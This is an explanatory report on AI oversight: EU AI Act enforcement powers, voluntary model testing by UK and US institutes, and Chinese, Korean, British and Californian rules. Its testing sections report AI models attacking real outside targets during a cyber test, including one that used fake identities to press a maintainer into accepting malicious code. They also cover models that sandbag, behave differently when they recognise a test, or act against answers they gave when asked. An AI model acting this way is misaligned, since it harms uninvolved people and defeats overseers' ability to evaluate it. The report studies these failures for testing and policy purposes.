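The Commission can request a withdrawal without first evaluating the model. Read literally, Article 93 also does not require the Commission to find that the provider has broken any duty.

Recital 164 suggests a narrower power. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* presents withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce "compliance with the obligations". On this view, the Commission would first need to find a breach. Article 82 offers some support, because it expressly lets national authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, while Article 93 has no equivalent wording for models.

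Withdrawal might also be available only as a last resort. Christoph describes it as the measure for "the most extreme case". Product-safety law generally gives a company the chance to fix a fault before an authority removes its product, but the AI Act does not apply that part of the law to models. A requirement to try other measures first would have to come from proportionality, the general EU law principle that an authority must choose the least burdensome measure that works.

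Proportionality applies under either interpretation, so before withdrawing a model the Commission would have to explain why fixing or restricting it was not enough. Whether there must also be a breach will seldom matter for models with systemic risk, because their providers must already assess and reduce that risk. If a model is dangerous enough to withdraw, its provider has probably failed to do so.

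Whether the Commission needs a breach before it can request a withdrawal matters more for smaller models. A start-up in Paris might release a model that is not classed as carrying systemic risk, and researchers might then discover that it gives useful help with making a biological weapon. The start-up has no duty under Article 55 to reduce this risk. If no breach is needed, the Commission could request a withdrawal at once. Otherwise it would first have to designate the model as carrying systemic risk, so that the duty applied. The wording of Article 93 better supports the reading that no breach is needed, but a cautious Commission would probably look for one anyway, so that the withdrawal could survive a challenge in court.

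### Hearings and binding commitments

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the 2019 product-safety regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Before deciding, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. In 2023 the Garante likewise stopped ChatGPT first and negotiated afterwards. A fine takes longer because the Commission's 2026 procedural rules give the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

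A provider can offer binding commitments to avoid an order, but these must reduce systemic risk, so they cannot settle a dispute about copyright, for example. It is unclear what happens if the provider breaks a commitment, because Article 101 does not list this among the grounds for a fine. The Commission might argue that a commitment counts as a measure under Article 93, but Article 101 refers to a measure the Commission has "requested", whereas commitments come from the provider. It would be safer for the Commission to reopen the case and prove another violation, such as a failure to reduce systemic risk. EU competition law avoids this problem by allowing fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover for breaking a commitment.

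### Fines but no daily penalties

The maximum fine for refusing documents or access is the usual 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, since the European Commission's text of Article 101 sets no lower limit. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million, which matches the figures in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities and certification bodies.

The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching "the relevant provisions" of the Act. The Future of Life Institute argues that these probably include procedural duties, such as appointing a representative in the EU or telling the Commission that a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold.

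A fine for past conduct may not be enough to make a provider obey an order it is still defying, so regulators often use periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until the company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments in a sentence about setting the amount of a fine, but no provision empowers the Commission to impose them on a model provider. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft.

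The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, created daily penalties, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The limit is 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply. A company with a turnover of €30 billion a year, or about €82 million a day, could owe up to about €4.1 million a day. At that rate, the penalties would take about 219 days to reach €900 million, the largest single fine for a model provider of that size, and would then keep growing.

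Without daily penalties, the Commission can still set a higher fine the longer a provider refuses to comply. It might also repeat its request and fine the provider for refusing again, although the provider would object that this punishes the same conduct twice. A company that earns more from staying on the market than it expects to pay in fines would have a financial reason to keep refusing.

### National powers over high-risk systems

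National authorities supervise most high-risk systems with powers closer to those in product-safety law. Article 74 applies the 2019 regulation to AI systems and gives the authorities access to documentation and training data. They can also demand a high-risk system's source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and if other checks have proved insufficient.

Under Article 79, if an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it investigates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. Other member states or the Commission can object, and under Article 81 the Commission then decides whether the measure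 was justified. Article 80 covers companies that wrongly claim their system is not high-risk.

Authorities can issue some orders because of missing paperwork alone. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, an authority can require a provider to supply missing technical documentation or add the CE marking, which is the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. If the problem persists, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or ensure that it is withdrawn or recalled. For models, Article 93 does not link missing paperwork to withdrawal as directly.

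Regulators have little to enforce with these powers for now, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had made both the system and the model it was built on. The Digital Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to cases where different companies in the same corporate group made the system and the model. It also gave the Office supervision of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, such as Grok on X. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

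If a company in Berlin builds a recruitment tool on GPT-5, German authorities supervise the tool and the Commission supervises the model. The Commission supervises both ChatGPT and GPT-5. A national authority that suspects a violation in a system supervised by the Commission's AI Office can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. The Office must also notify the national authority before removing a system from that country's market.

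The Omnibus gave the Office stronger powers over these systems but did not amend Articles 88 to 94 or 101, so the Office's powers over models stayed the same.

| Power | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect company premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Take the product off the market | By request | By order |
| Fine for breaking a binding commitment | Not expressly | Yes |
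| Daily penalties | No | Yes |

Inspectors can copy records, question staff and seal rooms, although they need a judge's permission where national law requires it. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared the inspection powers in a draft by the member states with those in competition law.

The Office could therefore search OpenAI's premises in Dublin in a case about ChatGPT, but not in one about GPT-5. It might still be able to use information from that search in a case about GPT-5, because the Omnibus allows it to use the information for any purpose of the AI Act. OpenAI would probably object if the Office had opened the ChatGPT case mainly to search the premises.

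The extra work may also strain the Office. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires that the Office receive "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure.

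## 2023 to 2026: Government institutes test models by agreement

The European Commission could not test an AI model under the AI Act until August 2026. By then, government researchers in Britain and the United States had been testing frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, for about two years. They had no legal power to demand access, so they asked developers, and most of the leading American ones eventually agreed.

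### Two institutes without legal powers

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Several governments and leading developers agreed there that states should help test new models before and after release. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff can test a model, tell the developer and ministers what they found, and publish results. They cannot order a developer to hand over a model, fix it or delay its launch. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations".

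The United States founded a similar institute around the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

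The US institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### What the agreements cover

The 2026 agreements provide for tests before release and for other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI can also test models after release, and developers "may" supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, which leaves that choice to them. Testers can use these versions to measure how much the model could help someone who stole the weights or got around the safeguards.

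The institute and the developer negotiate what each may publish. After an incident in July 2026, for example, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full records of the test, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Each organisation then published its own analysis. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a weakness helps attackers until the developer has fixed it. But if a developer could block unfavourable findings, the public would hear only about the tests its models passed.

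The US government has published less about its plans. On 3 August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model that passes has faced a demanding test.

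It also matters who directs the testers, because a government that wants its country's companies to win a technological race may not welcome findings that slow them down. CAISI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### When a developer declines or gives little time

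The Bletchley promises were not binding. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the British institute test a new model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch, but it remained uneven. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and told Time magazine that it had shared the model with AISI only afterwards.

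If a developer declines, an institute can wait for the launch and test the public version, with its safeguards on and its reasoning hidden or summarised. It can also complain in public, but this may damage its relationship with the developer. Institutes do not need an agreement to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In 2025 CAISI tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own computers.

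A developer can also agree to a test but leave only a few days for it. The testers will then run fewer tasks and have less time to work out how to get the best performance from the model. If they find a serious problem just before the launch, the developer must either delay the product or release it with a known fault. The two institutes warned in their joint reports of 2024 that they had tested for a limited period and that more time might have led to further findings.

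### Levels of access and what each can reveal

How much a tester learns also depends on the level of access.

| What testers receive | What they can find out |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the product responds to the public, with its safeguards on |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got round them |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the text mentions harm, or a suspicion of being in a test |
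| Permission to train the model further | Abilities that the model has but does not show when asked |
| Weights and internal activity | Signs of behaviour that does not appear in the answers |
| Training records, internal tests and usage logs | Why the model behaves as it does, and how often it fails in real use |

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Testers with "black-box" access can only send queries and read the answers. According to the paper, they can easily miss failures their queries do not trigger, and learn little about how to fix the ones they find. With "white-box" access to the weights, testers can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input will affect the output most. They can also study the model's internal activity and train it further. The paper's third category is "outside-the-box"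 access to documents, data and the developer's own test results.

Developers worry that deeper access could expose their trade secrets or model weights. Casper and colleagues suggested letting testers work on the weights remotely without being able to copy them, or in a secure room at the developer's offices, and writing penalties for leaks into contracts. These precautions reduce the risk, but a government that holds or can access the weights of several rival models is still an attractive target for spies.

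Later experiments have mostly supported the case for deeper access, but they have also shown its limits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 paper by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, many of them at AISI, one team trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify them. Queries alone failed because the models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Examining the models' internal activity was more promising but also unreliable. Training the models further on a single correct example consistently brought out their full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

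### A British test reaches a real software project

AISI tests hacking abilities on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model works by itself to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 its staff ran one challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, and the models had internet access so that they could download tools.

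On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They then found that in 10 of the 122 runs, models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

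In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It used fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It had a hard task and kept looking for ways to complete it. AISI had also made mistakes. In some runs, its instructions forbade the intended route to the solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried that route anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. These faulty instructions do not explain all of the model's behaviour, because it also attacked outsiders in some runs where it had what it needed.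 The staff had not told it to leave the wider internet alone, and they had no monitoring that could stop a run as it went wrong.

Testing Mythos 5 without safeguards and with open internet access showed AISI what the model would attempt, but left little to stop those attempts from reaching people outside the test. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding live monitoring and checking that tasks have a permitted solution. It has also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

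Private testers have made comparable mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into outside systems during tests built by an external partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. State testing is therefore not uniquely hazardous, but a government that accidentally attacks a stranger's software has a particular problem, because people would expect it to protect them.

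The incident also showed why governments might want their own testers. AISI noticed the behaviour, stopped it and published an account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It named models from two companies whose cooperation it depends on. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely.

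### One evaluation, step by step

AISI then tested whether Mythos 5's conduct had been a one-off. Its researchers built a new evaluation in which nothing could reach the real world, and ran it on eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports the results.

The researchers first chose a risk narrow enough to measure. They asked how often a model with a permitted cybersecurity task would attack someone outside that task. This tests what a model tends to do, whereas other evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model could complete an attack if asked.

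For the tests, the developers let AISI switch off the cyber filters and read the models' full written reasoning. Without the reasoning, the researchers could have counted attacks but would have known much less about why a model did not attack in the other runs.

Before a test, evaluators also try to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A poor result may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. Järviniemi and colleagues used the highest reasoning setting for seven of the models and a very high one for GPT-5.5. They allowed up to about 200 exchanges per run. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, because similar summaries had contributed to the July incident. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the limit of the text it could hold in memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its result may be too low.

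The researchers wrote 100 scenarios with the help of an automated system. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated every computer and website that the tested model contacted and generated plausible replies, so no action left the simulation. The researchers ran each scenario two to five times per model to measure the attack rates. They recorded how far each run went, from looking into an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

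The table gives the share of runs that reached this last stage.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

A single percentage would mean little without the other rows, which allow comparison between models from the same developer. The problem got worse between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5. Tests of ability often compare models with people too. AISI, for instance, grades some cyber tasks by the years of experience a human expert would need. A human comparison would add little here, since the concern is whether the model stays within its instructions.

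When Opus 5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Its zero rate is less reassuring than it looks, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might get past those obstacles.

The last step is to report the results with their limits. Järviniemi and colleagues note that they tested the models only on cybersecurity tasks and relied heavily on the models' own reasoning text, which may not reflect what drove the behaviour. Another weakness is that Opus 5, one of the eight models tested, also simulated the environment and classified the results.

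AISI had used this evaluation on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. It published the unfavourable result on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI could tell OpenAI and the public about the problem but had no power to hold back the release.

### What a test with no failures can prove

Claude Opus 5.5 did not try to deliver malicious code in any of its 300 runs, but this does not mean that it never would. If a model fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

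To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20.

The bound for Opus 5.5 is 3/300, or 1 per cent. AISI measured about the same rate for Opus 5, so these figures alone do not show that the newer model attacks less often. Mythos 5.1 failed once in 300 runs, which gives a bound of about 1.6 per cent.

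To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, a hundred times as many as Opus 5.5 had. A model with that failure rate would complete 300 runs without failing about 97 per cent of the time. If people then gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would fail about 100 of them.

Even these figures are valid only if the runs are independent, which they often are not. The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 came from 100 scenarios, each repeated three times. If the model always did the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats would add nothing, and the bound would rise to 3 per cent. In the July incident, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a failure in one run made failures in others more likely.

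Common failures are much easier to detect. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21 per cent of its runs in July, and at that rate 13 independent runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A fairly small test can therefore give a regulator good evidence that a model is dangerous, but the regulator would need an enormous one to conclude that a rare and serious failure will not happen. Testing is therefore better suited to justifying an order than to certifying a model as safe.

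Developers can look for rarer failures by searching records of what their models have already done. After its own incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and the search found no further cases as serious as the four the company already knew about. The scan was far larger than any test, but only Anthropic had the records. It could also have missed cases, as an earlier, smaller scan had.

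### Why real use may still differ

The calculations above apply only to tasks like those in the test. Users bring tasks that no tester thought of, and attackers do not choose their requests at random. If one wording in a million defeats a safeguard, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others.

A provider can also change a hosted model after the test by updating it or connecting it to new tools. If testers switch off safeguards that are on in the public product, the test may overstate the danger to the public.

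Test results also depend on how testers put their questions. AISI's researchers recreated the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 usually recognised that an attack would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly, but it kept attacking when they let it continue the task, including in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. It also kept attacking in 3 of 25 runs with a further section telling it not to. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in several other models, though its size depended on the wording of the question.

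A regulator that only questioned Mythos 5 would have received sensible answers and might have approved it. Testers could only discover the problem by giving the model a long, difficult task and watching what it did. Such a test is slower and more expensive than sending a list of questions, and it requires a safe place to run the model.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models can respond differently when something suggests that they are being tested, so test results may not reflect their typical behaviour.

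A test can exaggerate the danger if the model treats the people in a scenario as fictional and attacks them more readily than it would attack real people. It can also understate the danger if the model recognises that someone is checking its conduct and behaves better than usual.

AISI saw signs of both. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a correct statement that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate might be lower in a real network. The newer Anthropic models often showed suspicion that their behaviour was being tested, whereas that possibility appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs.

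Anthropic suggests that better training may have reduced the attacks in its newer models, but AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test, as XenoSpectrum explains. Both explanations could be true, and the published rates cannot distinguish between them. In earlier work on whether models sabotage safety research, AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but again could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

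Deeper access might help when models recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then behaved somewhat worse. Testers who can only send queries cannot try this. They can make scenarios more realistic, but the July incident shows the risk of including a live internet connection.

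A model's statement that it is in a simulation should not excuse its behaviour. In July, Mythos 5's reasoning described real people as invented characters, based on weak evidence that always favoured continuing the task. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) therefore treats containment as essential, however well a model is expected to behave. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model reasons that the setting is fake, because it can make the same mistake in real use.

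### Should testing be compulsory?

Voluntary testing can begin before a model reaches the market, when faults are easier to fix and nobody has built a product on the model. The AI Act's powers are harder to apply at that stage. A developer that trusts the testers may also give them more than an order would require, such as a version without filters and access to engineers who can explain odd results. AISI says developers let it disable their filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". A company that is only obeying an order has more reason to provide the minimum and communicate through lawyers.

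The main weakness of testing by agreement is that companies decide whether to take part. The least careful developer has the strongest reason to refuse, and a careful one may lose time to a rival that skips the tests. An institute also has a reason to be lenient about a developer's current model if it wants early access to the next one. AISI's publications on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are evidence against such leniency, but outsiders cannot see what an institute has decided not to publish.

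A compulsory power would cover unwilling developers and would still apply after a dispute with any of them. Regulators could also use it to get information that developers do not volunteer. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for completing tasks at the expense of sound reasoning, but they could not confirm this without detailed information about how Anthropic had trained it. A regulator that can demand documents could ask for that information, and the Commission may also order technical access.

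Compulsory testing has its own risks. A developer would have to hand its most valuable asset to a tester whose security it might not trust, and after July 2026 it could cite a real example. The state would also need to say who pays if a compulsory test harms a third party. A legal right to test is of little use to a regulator without the staff to do it. AISI's researchers could design and run a new evaluation within weeks of the incident because they already had the tools and experience.

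The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith". A secret framework makes that standard hard to meet, whether or not the tests are compulsory. But a regulator could normally rely on cooperation and use compulsion when a developer refuses to cooperate or will not share something the testers need.

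The US government has so far opted for more commitments from the companies. In early December 2026 the White House said that AI developers would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could provide many more skilled testers than the government employs. But a company can usually replace an auditor it hires, so much will depend on whether auditors may publish their findings and how much of each model they can inspect.

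## 2023 to 2026: What Chinese, South Korean, British and American laws allow

No law gives the British or American institute a right to test a model. China and South Korea have given their authorities more power, at least on paper, while California and New York mostly require companies to publish information and fine those that do not. Four questions help compare these laws with the AI Act: can the authority demand documents, can it test the model itself, can it stop supply, and what happens to a company that refuses?

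### China reviews a chatbot before its launch

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public.

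The April 2023 draft required a security assessment before any such service could open to the public. The final Article 17 limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). That phrase is broad, because any popular chatbot that answers questions about politics can influence public opinion. Most well-known Chinese chatbots have gone through the assessment.

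A company first tests its own model or hires someone to test it, following a technical standard from February 2024. The standard lists 31 risks, from calls to overthrow the socialist system to discrimination and the theft of business secrets. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of questions it should answer.

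The company then files the results with the CAC's provincial office, and officials can question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were questioning models from ByteDance, Alibaba and several start-ups. By the end of that year the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services. The law calls this a filing, not a licence, but a company that has to file cannot lawfully launch until it has filed, which in practice means it needs approval.

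The standard mostly concerns what a model writes. Its questions do not measure whether a model can break into a computer network, so a model with that ability could still pass with high marks.

The CAC also has powers after a service launches. In AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. Under Article 21, the authorities apply the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. If those laws contain no suitable penalty, the authorities can warn the company and order it to correct the problem, then suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked without the provider's cooperation.

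The reported removals mainly concern apps. Apple took many ChatGPT-like apps out of its Chinese store around the start of August 2023, shortly before the Measures took effect. In 2024 a district office of the CAC in Chongqing made an AI writing website switch off its text generation for 15 days because the site had produced banned content. In June 2025 the CAC announced that a national campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, agents and the small programs that run inside other apps. It did not say how many it had removed permanently. Most of the products were probably built on other companies' models, so the figure is weak evidence of how the CAC would treat a leading developer.

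China has no general AI law yet. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. A law could carry heavier penalties than the Measures, because Chinese ministries can create only minor penalties in such rules.

### Approval before release and withdrawal after it

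In an approval system, a product stays off the market until the authority approves it. The company has to supply the evidence, and any delay costs it money. In a withdrawal system, the product stays on the market until the authority acts, so the authority has to build the case for removing it while users bear the risk. If a dangerous fault takes three months to find, a careful review before release could spare the public three months of exposure to it, but the same review would delay a safe model by just as long.

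Approval has a clear advantage for open-weight models, because an authority can refuse a release before anyone has downloaded the weights.

One argument against requiring approval is that tests are better at exposing common failures than at ruling out rare ones. The authority also has to decide which updates to a hosted model need a new review. China's authority can correct mistaken approvals because it also has the power to take models off the market.

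Requiring approval also gives the state more control over what a model may output. China openly uses its review for political censorship. A democratic government could limit its review to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would need to write that limit into law and let companies challenge a refusal in court.

The AI Act does not require approval for general-purpose models. A provider must notify the Commission when its model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

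### South Korea can investigate, but its fines are tiny

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The Act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI. It sets further duties for "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in medicine or lending, and for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

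Article 40 of the Korean Act covers "fact-finding investigations", in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation. If the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can demand records from the company. It can also send officials to the company's offices, which the Commission cannot do with providers of general-purpose models. But the Korean Act does not expressly give the ministry a right to test a model.

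The law firm Cooley (2026) writes that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. Article 40 itself refers to stopping or correcting a violation, so the ministry would first have to find one. A dangerous model that broke no rule would be hard to remove under this Act.

A company that ignores an order or refuses an inspection can be fined up to 30 million won, about $21,000, according to Cooley. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) notes that a company that breaches the duties on high-impact AI can be fined only if it then disobeys a corrective order.

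These sums are very small for the companies. A foreign AI company may have to appoint a representative in South Korea if its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of 1 trillion won. At the AI Act's rate of 3 per cent, a company with that revenue could owe 30 billion won, a thousand times as much. If a company obeys a South Korean order, it will be to stay on good terms with the government or protect its reputation.

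Being fined for ignoring an order can also bring a company under the representative rule. The ministry then has someone in the country to deal with, which may be more useful to it than the fine.

For now, the ministry is barely using these powers. It announced a grace period of at least one year, until January 2027 or later, for investigations and fines. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that the grace period also covers corrective orders. According to Chambers, the ministry expects to investigate only in exceptional circumstances during that time.

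The ministry presents the delay as time for companies to adapt. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government used the detailed rules under the Act to delay its consequences and narrow its reach. It quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The criticism seems fair for 2026, although the ministry can start using its powers under the Act when the grace period ends.

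### Britain still relies on older laws

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. By the end of 2025 the government had not published a bill. AISI still depended on developers' consent when it investigated Mythos 5 in autumn 2026.

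Other British regulators have compulsory powers, though for narrower purposes. Under the Online Safety Act 2023 the communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from online services and make a company test its systems while officials watch remotely. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers or app stores cut off a service.

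Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 was written for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. It therefore covers Grok's images when people share them on X, and Ofcom opened an investigation into X over those images in January 2026. As passed, the Act may not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time and does not search the web.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, can order a company to stop using personal data, much as the Garante did in Italy. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. It warned that Snap might have to stop offering the chatbot in Britain until the company had properly assessed the risks to users' privacy. Snap revised its assessment, and the authority closed the case in May 2024 without ordering a shutdown.

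If AISI found that a new model gave expert help with making a nerve agent, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner could act only if there was also a breach of the laws on online content or personal data.

### California and New York make developers disclose their risks

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue over a threat to public safety before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and a year later signed SB 53, which contains neither provision.

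California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation.

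California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this approach a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which rules written too early may not work but waiting may leave people exposed. The paper describes verification by the state as the other half of the approach, but says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. At present, SB 53 gives officials no right to repeat a company's tests if they doubt the results.

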